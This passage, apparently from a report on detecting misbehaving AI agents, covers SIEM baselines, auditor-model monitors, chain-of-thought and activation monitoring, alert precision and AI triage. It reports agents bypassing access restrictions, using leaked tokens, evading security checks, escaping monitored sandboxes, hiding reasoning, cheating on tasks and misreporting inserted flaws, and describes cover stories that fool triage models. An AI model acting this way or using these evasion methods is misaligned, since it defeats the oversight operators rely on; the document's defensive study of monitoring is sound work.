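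All of these studies concern the kinds of attacks human intruders carry out, so none of them measures how often a SIEM catches a misbehaving agent. Their figures are a reasonable guide to how often it would catch intrusions by agents. They don't indicate how often it would catch an agent's false statements, because overstating how many invoices it has checked, for example, isn't a technique that a catalog of attacks would list.

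### Comparing an account with its own past

Anomaly detection doesn't need a rule for each technique. The software measures what is usual for an account, known as its baseline, and flags large departures from it. A simple version calculates

z = (today's value − the account's average) ÷ the account's standard deviation

and raises an alert when z is above 3, say. The standard deviation is a measure of how much the value normally varies.

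Suppose, with invented figures, that the sales agent reads an average of 200 customer rows a day with a standard deviation of 50. On a day when it reads 5,000, z is 96, which would clearly trigger an alert. This could catch an agent that copied the whole customer table, even though it had permission to read every row. But the agent in the example read no more rows than usual. The phone numbers only made its e-mail longer, perhaps 26 kilobytes against an average of 20 and a standard deviation of 6. That gives a z of 1, which is common.

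Another version compares an account with its peers. If one of ten people doing the same job downloads fifty times as much as the others, the difference stands out even if that person has always done it. This comparison can fail for agents when they run on the same model. If an update causes all ten agents on a sales team to include phone numbers, none of them will look unusual beside the others.

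Comparing an account with its own past is also less reliable for agents. A general-purpose agent might be asked to summarize twenty customers on Monday and to remove duplicates from a table of 40,000 on Tuesday. Tuesday's work would produce a very high z even though it was harmless. Many of the signs that give away a stolen human account, such as activity at three in the morning or hundreds of files opened in a minute, are normal for an agent, so the company has to switch off those checks for agents or ignore them.

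Updating an agent's model also makes it harder to keep a valid baseline. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says that a baseline takes at least several weeks to build and has to be updated as the network and its users change. It adds that if something is already wrong while the baseline is being built, the system may accept it as normal. A company that needs four weeks to build a baseline and changes its agents' model every twelve weeks would be without a valid one a third of the time. If the new model misbehaved from its first day, that behavior would become part of the baseline.

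However, an agent with a narrow job is arguably easier to monitor than an office worker, who reads the news, changes roles, goes on holiday and sometimes works from a hotel. If an agent only matches invoices to orders, its operator can list in advance the two or three systems it should ever contact, and write a rule that fires on contact with any other. A single connection to Tor, like the one that exposed the agents at AISI, would then be a strong signal on the first day, without a baseline.

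This is true but limited, and it is a reason to give agents narrow jobs. But an operator who can write such a list can often use it to block the connection, which is better than an alert. Many companies also want agents that can handle varied work with a browser and a command line, and a short list of permitted destinations would prevent much of that work. The false police tip, for example, went out through an ordinary web form. A narrow agent can also misbehave within its scope. The sales agent contacted only the database and the mail server, both of which it was supposed to use.

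### Agents as insiders

Schuett (2026), in *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem*, treats agents as insider risks, like employees and contractors who misuse access the company gave them, because agents can work with legitimate credentials and improvise. Malware usually has to arrive as an unfamiliar program and gain access it doesn't have, and a detection rule can match either step. An insider already has access and can do serious harm just by opening files and sending them somewhere.

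The rule sets that Virkud and colleagues studied cover this kind of activity much less. The table gives the share of ATT&CK techniques for which the three products had at least one rule.

| Attacker's goal | Covered by all three | Covered by at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining higher privileges | 85% | 92% |
| Finding out what systems and data exist | 27% | 80% |
| Collecting data | 24% | 71% |
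| Getting data out | 11% | 44% |

Part of the difference may be due to the products, which mainly watch laptops and servers, whereas other tools watch outgoing traffic. But Picus's 2026 results, which measure blocking instead of rules, show a similar pattern. Underhill reports that customers' defenses stopped about 90 percent of attempts to move to another machine by starting a service there, and about 85 percent of attempts to get around Windows' prompt for administrator rights. They stopped only about 10 percent of attempts to look for data and collect it. A company can't block those actions entirely, because its staff look for files and collect data all day.

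MITRE researchers Cunningham and Feffer (2026), in *Context to Confidence*, call a technique "ambiguous" when the observable data are not enough to tell whether the intent behind it is malicious. They propose resolving the ambiguity with context, meaning details of the action itself, what came before and after it, and the surrounding circumstances. To help a company decide what to collect, they also rank log sources by a score that combines context with five other qualities, such as how much noise a source adds and how quickly it reports.

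Context of this kind would help with some agents. If an agent reads a file of passwords, opens a connection to an outside server, and then deletes the file's access log, each step might be innocent, but together they are alarming. Context doesn't make the customer summary any more suspicious. The agent was working for a manager who had asked for a summary, and it ran the query before e-mailing a colleague, so all the context in the logs supports the innocent reading.

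When a security team investigates a human insider, it can ask the person what they were doing, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends giving teams the authority to do so. An agent's explanation of its own actions is weaker evidence, but its operator can have a transcript of its work, which no employer has for its staff. The transcript rarely reaches the SIEM. Most SIEM vendors charge by log volume, and the Centre sensibly advises companies to send only logs with security value and to extract only the fields they need. Companies that follow this advice will tend to leave transcripts out.

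Even a complete SIEM covers only its owner's systems. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent researching government spending on medicines got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal and opened non-public files. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, heard about it on September 10, twelve weeks later. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI Agent* (Goli, 2026) contrasts this case with AISI's, where an alert led to containment within an hour. The agent's visits to the government website presumably appeared in OpenAI's network monitoring as ordinary research for its task.

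A company can still adapt its SIEM to agents at modest cost. It can add the agent's identity, the run and the type of task to each log entry, then write rules that use them, such as one that raises an alert when a summary task deletes records. These rules would catch some misuse of permitted access that commercial products' rules miss. They would not catch the phone numbers, because "summarize our customers" is an approved task, and deciding what belongs in a summary requires reading the request and the e-mail together.

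## Using a second model to read agent transcripts

A second language model can do that reading. The company gives it the manager's request, the query and the text of the e-mail, and asks whether the e-mail goes beyond the request. The model can flag phone numbers the manager never asked for, even if nobody wrote a rule about them.

A fixed rule tests properties of an action, such as its type, its destination or the words in it. But the same action can be right for one task and wrong for another. Deleting 300 files is right if somebody asked the agent to clear out an old project, but a serious mistake if somebody asked it to rename the files. To tell these cases apart with rules, a company would have to foresee each kind of task. A second model can follow one general instruction and read the task each time.

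This works less well when the request is vague. If the manager had asked for "anything useful about our customers", the phone numbers might have been welcome, and even a careful human reader couldn't be sure. Reading a transcript also requires much more computation than running a rule, especially when an agent takes hundreds of actions.

### A gate and an auditor

To reduce the cost, Zhang and colleagues put a set of cheap rules, which they call a gate, in front of the model. In the customer example, their monitor would work like this:

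1. The agent decides to send the e-mail, and the monitoring software holds it back.
2. The gate checks the pending e-mail. Some of its rules look at one action alone, while others look for a sequence, such as sensitive data reaching the agent and then something leaving. A customer query followed by an e-mail would probably match. If no rule matches, the e-mail goes out unread.
3. If a rule matches, an auditor model receives the task, the agent's most recent records and a description of the rule. The software keeps everything the agent wrote but shortens ordinary tool output, so the auditor would see the whole e-mail but perhaps not every row of the table.
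4. The auditor answers "benign", "suspicious" or "malicious" and cites the records that support its answer.
5. One "malicious" verdict or three "suspicious" ones flag the run. The software then blocks the pending action, shuts the agent down and keeps the auditor's explanation as an incident report.

This design can stop an action before it takes effect, which a SIEM alert can't. However, the threshold in the last step is better suited to blatant misbehavior than to subtle cases. Unrequested phone numbers look more like carelessness than malice, so the auditor might well label the e-mail "suspicious", and a single "suspicious" verdict would not stop it from being sent.

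Zhang and colleagues didn't write the rules by hand. They began with one rule that selected every action that could change something or send information out, and a general instruction for the auditor. Another model then looked at the harmful runs this setup had missed and the harmless ones it had flagged, and proposed new rules and a new instruction. The researchers kept a revision only if it raised this score:

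J = recall − false-positive rate − 0.1 × (token cost ÷ starting token cost)

Tokens are the fragments of text by which model providers measure use and set prices. After five rounds on 80 runs, recall had risen from 47.5 to 95 percent, the false-positive rate from 5 to 7.5 percent, and the cost had fallen from 34,300 tokens per run to 15,700. The score was then

J = 0.95 − 0.075 − 0.1 × (15.7 ÷ 34.3) = 0.83,

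compared with 0.33 at the start. The weight of 0.1 means that cutting the token cost to zero would be worth no more than ten points of recall. A point of false positives counts exactly as much as a point of recall. That is reasonable when half the runs are harmful, as they were here, but a company whose runs are nearly all harmless would want to penalize false alarms much more heavily.

### Results on new tasks

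The transcripts came from OpenAgentSafety, a public benchmark of simulated office work in which some coworkers press the agent to do unsafe things. Zhang and colleagues used stored runs by four older models and kept the 303 in which two separate checks agreed on whether the run was safe. They tested the final monitor on 149 runs, 81 of them unsafe, from tasks not used for tuning.

| Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
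|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor reads every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| With gate, before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| With gate, after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned monitor caught 59 of the 81 unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 4 of the 68 safe ones, using less than a third of the tokens. At this rate, the hypothetical company with 5,000 runs a day would use 73 million tokens a day instead of 239 million. It could use many more in practice, because these benchmark runs were short.

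The auditor that read everything caught ten unsafe runs that the tuned monitor missed. In five of them, the monitor's gate didn't send the crucial action to its auditor. One of these actions was the agent's final report, which none of the rules covered. An agent that had checked 30 invoices but claimed to have checked 400 would make that claim in its final report, so it seems worth sending every final report to the auditor, which would add one audit per run. In the other five runs, the monitor's auditor read the crucial action but judged it too mildly, which better gate rules wouldn't fix.

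The figure of 72.8 percent also needs a large correction. The auditor model's provider runs safety filters, which sometimes refused to process transcripts with harmful content. Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as a detection, and 14 of the 59 detections were based only on refusals. In one case, the word "silently" in a task that asked for screenshots every few seconds triggered the refusal, and removing the word ended it. Treating a refusal as an alarm is a sensible precaution, but a refusal doesn't show that the auditor identified misbehavior in the run. Without the refusals, recall would be at least 55.6 percent.

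The test was probably also easier because Zhang and colleagues left out runs on which the two checks disagreed, which presumably include many of the ambiguous ones. They don't report recall separately for subtle cases, so their result can't replace the invented 10 percent in the first section's table. The false-positive rate is also uncertain. It was 5.9 percent on the final test but 24.2 percent on an earlier set with 33 safe runs.

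The researchers also simulated two attacks on groups of cooperating agents. The monitor caught all 20 attack runs and flagged none of the 20 harmless ones. However, the harmless runs did not include legitimate sensitive operations, which an auditor would be most likely to mistake for an attack.

### Actions alone, or actions and reasoning

The auditor in this design also reads the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. A monitor can work without this reasoning, and often has to because some providers encrypt it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measures how much monitorability is lost without it. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict some property of an agent's behavior, such as whether it cheated.

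OpenAI built 13 evaluations of three types. In one type, the researchers changed something in the agent's surroundings and tested whether a monitor could tell why the agent's behavior had changed. In another, they listed the possible ways to solve a problem and tested whether the monitor could tell which one the agent had used. The remaining evaluations tested whether the monitor could predict a measurable result, such as cheating on a programming task.

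In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Longer reasoning made agents easier to monitor, and extra effort by the monitor helped more when it could read that reasoning. But monitorability was very low in a test of whether a monitor could detect reasoning about pleasing the user.

An agent's reasoning can help a monitor recognize unauthorized actions. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that during the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, one agent using a leaked login token wrote in its reasoning, "This is arguably unauthorized". A monitor that saw only the agent's request would have had to infer that the token belonged to someone else.

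An agent's reasoning is much less useful to a monitor when the agent treats what it is doing as acceptable. If Anthropic is right that its model was treating the false police tip as example content, the reasoning behind the tip may have looked innocent. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) describes research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue. The actions are better evidence then. A monitor could compare the tip with the task, or count how many invoices the agent had opened before it claimed to have checked 400.

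OpenAI also tried questioning agents after they had finished, for example by asking whether they had done "something sketchy". This helped the monitor, but mainly when it could read the reasoning behind the reply, because the models were not forthcoming in the replies themselves.

### Recent models are harder to monitor

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended more investment in reading models' written reasoning but warned that the opportunity to do so might be fragile. In March 2026, OpenAI still considered it unlikely that models' control over their own reasoning posed a major risk to monitoring.

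That assessment was soon out of date. On December 2, 2026, AISI published results from its pre-release tests of new models, summarized in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

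Models can now solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, an independent test on a wider range of tasks, puts the figure at roughly 15 to 40 minutes. The testing group's earlier median forecast, using data up to April 2026, was that models could pass seven minutes by 2028.

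A monitor can't read reasoning that the agent doesn't write down. This matters most for elaborate misbehavior, which until recently an agent would have had to plan in writing. It matters less for the customer summary, because an agent needs little planning to add a column of phone numbers to an e-mail.

Models have also become better at keeping specified content out of their written reasoning when testers tell them to, although they struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. Monitors that see only actions have become less reliable. AISI told models to break out of a simulated test environment while one of these monitors was running. In the weakest environment, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alert in 45 percent of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so undetected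 escapes happened in about 16 percent of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

These tests measure what models can do when instructed, and AISI does not estimate how often they do it in ordinary use. OpenAI makes the same point about its finding that Astra could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions, and adds that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions. This is a fair caution against reading the results as a description of daily behavior, but it is less reassuring about monitoring, because monitors are meant for the times when an agent does not behave as its developer expected. Good behavior in tests is also weaker evidence than it used to be, because in 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

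AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehavior is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. A recall figure measured on one model may therefore not hold for the next. The agents in Zhang and colleagues' test ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, which are several generations old, so even the corrected figure of 55.6 percent may be too high for the agents companies use now.

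### Why a replay flatters a monitor

OpenAI already had chain-of-thought monitors in July 2026, but they did not run on the evaluations in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. The company has since tried its tools on what happened. OpenAI states that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. It also tested "auto-review", in which a second model checks any tool call that needs elevated permissions before the call runs. In preliminary experiments, this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested. (The company's shorter public account has "a multitude" of dangerous actions instead of "most", which is a weaker claim.)

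Both claims are plausible because some of the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. A monitor that failed this test would be hard to justify using. But passing it is only weak evidence of how the monitor would do on the next incident, for several reasons.

OpenAI says it used hindsight in its retrospective transcript reviews to improve recall of the types of behavior that occurred in the incident. If the deployed monitor benefits from the same improvements, OpenAI tested it partly on the material that had shaped it. Zhang and colleagues' results give an idea of how much this can matter. Their recall was 95 percent on the runs they used for tuning and 72.8 percent on new tasks, even though both sets came from the same benchmark and the same four models. A new kind of incident would probably differ from the last one more than those new tasks differed from the tuning runs.

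The incident also gave a monitor an unusual number of chances. Suppose a poor monitor flags only 5 percent of dangerous actions, and that each action is an independent chance. Over 100 such actions, the probability of at least one flag is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.994.

The same monitor would have a 5 percent chance of flagging a single e-mail with unrequested phone numbers. In practice, the chances of flagging each action are not independent, because a monitor that misunderstands one action will often misunderstand the next. But an attack that lasts for days is still far easier to notice than one bad e-mail. To give early warning, the monitor only has to flag one of the first few signs, and OpenAI's claim about paging staff is about this kind of warning.

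A replay of harmful runs also doesn't measure false alarms. A monitor that flagged every action by every agent would have alerted the security team in time, but the team would soon have stopped reading its alerts.

Finally, a stored transcript can't show whether an agent would have given up or tried something else if auto-review had blocked its action in July. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the research groups METR and Redwood Research, which examined the incident independently, found that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies. The agents might have tried to evade another check too. Even if staff had been paged, they would still have had to judge the alert correctly, which they had not done with an earlier one in June.

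### Reading a model's internal activity

If models write down less of their reasoning, their developers can try to read it from the models' activations, the long lists of numbers that represent what a language model is processing. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method developed at Anthropic for turning these numbers into text.

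The method uses two models that start as copies of the model under study. The first writes a description of an activation, and the second reconstructs the activation's numbers from that description alone. Anthropic trains the two together to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original. Leaving something important out of a description makes the activation harder to reconstruct, so the descriptions tend to become more informative during training.

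In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, this method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. A monitor that read only the transcript could have missed this. But the training rewards reproducing the numbers accurately and doesn't directly reward descriptions that are true or easy to understand. The researchers therefore checked their audit findings with independent methods, which would be difficult to do for every alert in a live system.

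Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, now prioritizes monitoring misaligned behavior that a model doesn't put into words. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team is concerned that monitors limited to outputs and written reasoning will become less effective. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. One example is Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

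Most companies that use agents couldn't run such a monitor, because they rent the model and never receive its activations. They depend on the developer to run it and tell them what it finds. A company that runs an openly available model on its own machines could run one itself, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their training code and finished versions for several such models. Even then, the method can reveal only what the model represents internally. If the sales agent assumed that a colleague would want the phone numbers, its activations might contain an intention to be helpful and nothing alarming.

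## Alert volume and false alarms

Somebody has to check the alerts from a monitor, whether it reads logs, transcripts or activations. The share of alerts that are false alarms depends partly on the monitor's accuracy and partly on how rare misbehavior is.

### Precision and the base rate

Precision is the share of alerts that turn out to be real misbehavior. It follows from the monitor's recall, its false-positive rate (the share of harmless runs that it flags) and the base rate, which is the share of all runs that contain misbehavior:

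precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose a company's agents complete 1,000,000 runs a day and one in 10,000 is bad, or 100 a day. A monitor with 90 percent recall flags 90 of them. If its false-positive rate is 1 percent, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless runs. Its precision is about 0.9 percent, meaning that 90 of its 10,089 alerts are for bad runs. At ten minutes per alert, checking every alert would take about 210 eight-hour shifts a day.

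Better recall would hardly help, because a monitor that caught all 100 bad runs would still have a precision of only 1 percent. For at least half its alerts to be real, a monitor that caught 90 of the bad runs could raise no more than 90 false alerts, a false-positive rate of about 0.009 percent (90 ÷ 999,900). The table repeats the calculation for a base rate of two bad runs in a million.

| Bad runs | False-positive rate | Real alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision | Shifts a day |
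|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 210 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.009% | 90 | 90 | 50% | 4 |
| 2 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 1.8 | 10,000 | 0.02% | 208 |
| 2 in 1,000,000 | 0.00018% | 1.8 | 1.8 | 50% | under 0.1 |

A false-positive rate of 1 percent is optimistic. The tuned monitor that Zhang and colleagues tested wrongly flagged 5.9 percent of safe runs, which would mean 59,000 false alerts a day at this volume. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, credits Axelsson with formalizing this problem for intrusion detection more than two decades ago.

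Few companies would pay for 210 shifts. Ten analysts could check 480 alerts a day, and if they picked them at random, they would reach about four of the 90 real ones. The company would then catch about 4 percent of the misbehavior, even though the monitor flags 90 percent of it.

### Published rates of flagged behavior

The two base rates in the table match figures that Anthropic published in April 2026 in its system card (a report on a new model's tests and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview. Through automated monitoring of its own staff's use, Anthropic found attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01 percent of the model's responses and clearly dishonest behavior in less than 0.0002 percent, or two in a million. For example, earlier versions of the model sometimes inserted a security flaw into software they had been asked to check, then reported the flaw as if it had already been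 there.

Rates during training were higher. In a review of several hundred thousand training transcripts, Anthropic's tool flagged the model for escalating its access in about 0.2 percent of episodes. The model tried to get around network restrictions and reach the internet in about 0.05 percent, and succeeded in about 0.01 percent.

None of these figures should be treated as the true rate of misbehavior per run, partly because a rate per completion can differ from a rate per run. If a run consists of 100 completions, and each bad completion falls in a different run, then 0.01 percent of completions is 1 percent of runs. At that base rate, the monitor in the example would have a precision of 48 percent instead of 0.9 percent. A company using a published rate therefore has to know what the developer counted.

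Another difficulty is that a monitor's flags include false alarms and leave out whatever the monitor missed:

flagged share = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Anthropic's alignment risk update for the same model states that one of the company's monitors flags 1.2 percent of internal traffic. Suppose that monitor catches 90 percent of misbehavior. If its false-positive rate is 1.10 percent, the true rate of misbehavior is about 0.11 percent. If its false-positive rate is 1.19 percent, the true rate is about 0.011 percent, a tenth as high. Hardly anyone knows a monitor's false-positive rate that precisely, so the flagged share alone is little help in estimating the true rate.

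Filtering the flags removes false alarms but also some real cases. Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake. Anthropic's monitor flagged both incidents, but the pipeline never passed them to a researcher, probably because its second stage focuses on a few high-risk kinds of behavior. The monitors also read only a sample of some types of traffic. The published shares are therefore best read as rough lower limits for the kinds of misbehavior the monitors look for, in work that Anthropic's staff gave the model.

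Staged tests produce much higher rates, which vary widely between tests of the same model. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of third-party notes on the system card, lists a failure rate for Mythos Preview of 0.8 percent in one test of destructive actions and 18 to 25 percent in another, where the model continued from partly prefilled transcripts. According to *Section 4a* of the same notes, the model cheated 37.5 percent of the time on coding problems that were impossible to solve honestly.

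A staged test measures how often a model misbehaves once it is in a tempting situation. To estimate the rate in ordinary use, a company would have to multiply that result by how often the situation arises. If a model cheats on 37.5 percent of impossible tasks, and one task in 1,000 is impossible, this cheating occurs in about 0.04 percent of all runs. If one task in 100 is impossible, the figure is about 0.4 percent. Few companies know which is closer for their own work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that error rates on its deliberately difficult safety tests don't represent average traffic.

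Comparing two models on the same ordinary tasks avoids some of these problems. OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of its programming agent, and Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as its predecessor. The drop is encouraging, but Astra is also harder to monitor, so missed misbehavior could account for some of it.

### False alarms and harmless true ones

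The best evidence on how large numbers of alerts affect people comes from security operations centers, the teams that handle alerts about attacks on an organization's systems. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and then interviewed 21 in seven centers. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools frequently raise false alarms and two disagreed. One respondent found one real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, and another found 50 in every 200.

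The 99 percent in the title is one analyst's estimate, and it includes many alarms that correctly matched a rule. Analysts distinguish a false alarm, where the event never happened, from a "benign trigger", where the event matched the rule but had a legitimate explanation. Interviewees said that most of their supposed false positives were benign triggers. For example, one customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use.

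This may help explain a disagreement in the research. In *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (2019), Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues interviewed 18 staff members who complained about the number of alerts but didn't see false positives as a major problem. If the tools were mostly detecting what they were designed to detect, it makes sense that the volume of alerts bothered staff more than false positives did.

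For agents, these two kinds of alarm need different remedies. If a rule flags a deletion that never happened, an engineer can fix the rule. If it correctly flags a deletion that someone requested, the rule is fine and the analyst needs to see the request. Both count as false positives in the calculation above because the activity was harmless, and both take time to check.

Yang, Chen and colleagues measured the proportions directly in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*. They obtained 115 million network alerts from April 2018 to July 2022 from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, an American research center. The center's tools raised between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day.

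| Type of alert | Share |
|---|---|
| Connected with a successful attack | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempt | at least 27% |
| Benign trigger | 49% |

If the security team's nine members had split the alerts evenly and spent ten seconds on each one, every member would have needed more than seven hours a day at the low end of that range and 41 hours a day at the high end. They didn't read them all, and from 2020 a router handled some automatically. The team had SOC 2 certification, which evidently didn't require it to keep the number of alerts manageable.

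Despite the volume of alerts, four of the 11 successful attacks in the period couldn't be detected from the network alerts. These figures come from a single center with an unusually open network and exclude alerts from its other tools, so they are a case study rather than an average.

Failed attempts probably deserve more attention when an agent makes them. A research center can't do much about strangers who scan its network and find nothing. But an operator controls its own agent, and an agent that fails to get around a restriction may try again and succeed. Anthropic describes many of the attempts it detected as ineffective, yet they are a useful warning about the model.

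### Does a heavier load make people less accurate?

Analysts feel overloaded, but how many real cases they miss as a result is less clear. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of one security operations center (SOC) real alarms from their own workplace. The employees judged 83 percent of them correctly but could rarely give a correct reason.

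That is a respectable score, but people, like monitors, can still raise mostly false alarms when real incidents are rare. If analysts were wrong about 17 percent of both the real and the false alerts in the earlier example, they would dismiss 15 of the 90 real ones and escalate 1,700 false ones, so only about 4 percent of the escalated cases would be real. A researcher also asked the participants to explain each decision, which probably made them more careful than they would be near the end of a shift.

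None of these studies varied the number of alerts and measured how accuracy changed. Staff at the retailer Target ignored a correct malware alarm in 2013, and OpenAI's staff let an evaluation continue after an alert in June 2026, but neither case shows how much the volume of alerts contributed to the failure.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* used simulations, with no human participants, to measure the share of attacks a detection system could find while raising no more than ten false positives a day. When the simulated company grew to ten times its size, that share fell from 62 to 32 percent for one combination of methods. Computation per event stayed about the same, but the same limit on false positives now covered ten times as much harmless activity.

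AI monitors can also miss more when a single transcript contains a lot of harmless text. In one of Anthropic's tests, a monitor caught 87 percent of a set of difficult cases. When the company put 200,000 tokens of harmless text before each case, the monitor caught 63 percent. When it added another 200,000 tokens after each case, the monitor caught 32 percent. Anthropic considers the last test less like its real setup, where the monitor reads a transcript many times as it grows. The test would be closer to the setup of a company that saves money by running its monitor once, at the end of a long transcript.

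### Grouping, ranking and thresholds

The simplest way to reduce the load is to group related alerts. In November 2021, an attacker broke into a database server at the supercomputing center and used it to attack other machines. Yang and colleagues' reconstruction of the attack includes about 1,100 alerts, of which 1,069 concerned login attempts from that server. If these were grouped into one case, an analyst could deal with them in one investigation.

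Grouping alerts helps when misbehavior raises many of them. The agent that added phone numbers to a customer summary sent one e-mail, which would raise at most one alert, so there would be nothing to group.

Another method is to rank alerts by risk and have analysts work down the list until they run out of time. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested five assumptions about when an alert is likely to be real: when its rule's author rated the rule as severe, when many alerts pile up on the same machine or account, when the alerts there are of several types, when the alert's type is rare, and when the alert doesn't recur on a regular schedule.

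The researchers used eight sets of alerts from one company network and four test environments. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen real alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one. A random order scores 0.5. Ranking by the rule's severity alone scored 0.72 on average, and combining all five assumptions scored 0.92.

That is a large improvement, and the method needs no training data and little computing power. Even so, with 9,999 false alerts a day, the average real alert would rank below about 800 false ones (0.08 × 9,999), compared with 2,800 under severity alone. Ten analysts who check 480 alerts would probably find many of the real ones near the top of the list and miss the rest. They would likely miss subtle misbehavior, because a single unremarkable action lacks the accumulation or variety that would raise its score.

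A company can also raise the threshold at which its monitor flags a run. Suppose, with invented figures, that this lowers recall from 90 to 60 percent and the false-positive rate from 1 to 0.1 percent. The monitor now raises 60 real alerts and 1,000 false ones, which would take 22 shifts to check. It misses 30 more bad runs, but ten analysts who pick 480 of these alerts at random would find 27 real ones instead of four. Higher recall helps only if analysts have time to check the extra alerts, so a company should choose its threshold based on its staffing.

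Security teams also write exceptions for alerts that keep turning out to be harmless. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that these exceptions accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules. An exception for one agent's nightly export would presumably remain after the company switched that agent to a new model.

Rules tuned to known cases can also miss new types of attack. In the *Dynamic Reasoning* simulations, rules with exceptions learned from harmless activity caught 85 percent of attacks of the types that existed when the rules were tuned, but only 22 percent of attacks from ten types added later. A more sophisticated method that combined signals from linked accounts and machines caught 97 percent of the original types and 30 percent of the later ones.

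### AI triage and what it dismisses

A language model can make the first decision on each alert. In the same simulations, the models cost at most about $0.009 per alert, or roughly $90 a day for the 10,089 alerts in the example. Agent transcripts would cost more to process because they are longer than the log extracts in the simulations, but still far less than paying for 210 shifts.

*CORTEX* (2025), which proposes a team of cooperating models for triage, cites an earlier system called AACT that learned from analysts' past decisions. AACT reportedly closes harmless alerts automatically and dismisses few real ones by mistake. But a system trained to imitate analysts can also learn their mistakes, and past decisions contain few examples of misbehavior that everyone missed.

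The *Dynamic Reasoning* simulations are more informative because their author knew where every attack was. Before triage, the detection system found 39 of 73 attacks and raised about 33 false positives a day. Two Google models then decided which alerts to close.

| Model | False positives left a day | Alerts showing an attack that the model closed | Detected attacks left with no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
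| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 |

Both models removed about 90 percent of the false positives, but also 31 to 44 percent of the attacks that the system had already found. A company that measured only the reduction in its alert queue would consider the models very successful.

The higher figure, the share of alerts closed, may be the relevant one for subtle misbehavior by an agent. Many of the simulated attacks raised several alerts, so if the model closed one, the others could still flag the attack. A bad run that raises only one alert would be missed if the model closed it. At these rates, triage in the earlier example would leave about 1,000 false alerts and between 43 and 58 of the 90 real ones.

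Plausible explanations misled the models more than crude tricks did. Text such as "ignore previous instructions" almost never worked. When a simulated attacker could write into fields such as a justification and retry after each verdict, within eight attempts flash-lite closed 56 percent of the attacks it had previously passed to analysts. The successful texts were cover stories, such as a claim that a team had authorized a debugging tool for an urgent repair. An agent with no malicious intent can produce similar text, because agents routinely explain their actions in terms of their task, and one that has misunderstood the task will give a sincere but wrong explanation.

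Limiting what the model may decide makes AI triage safer. In the study's recommended design, alerts with a high risk score go straight to analysts, and the model can close the others only if it states a confidence of at least 0.9. With Gemini 4, false positives fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day across three simulated worlds. Only 25 of the 127 detected attacks depended on the model's verdict, and it lost none of them, though it lost four attacks on three new worlds.

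This result depends on conditions that agents may not meet. In the first three worlds, the model closed alerts that showed attacks, but each of those attacks had another alert elsewhere. Several small models that the author trained for the task stated a confidence of 0.9 on every answer, so the confidence limit never stopped them from closing any alerts. On attack types that nobody had used for tuning, the whole system detected only 17 percent, mostly because of what happened before the model saw any alerts.

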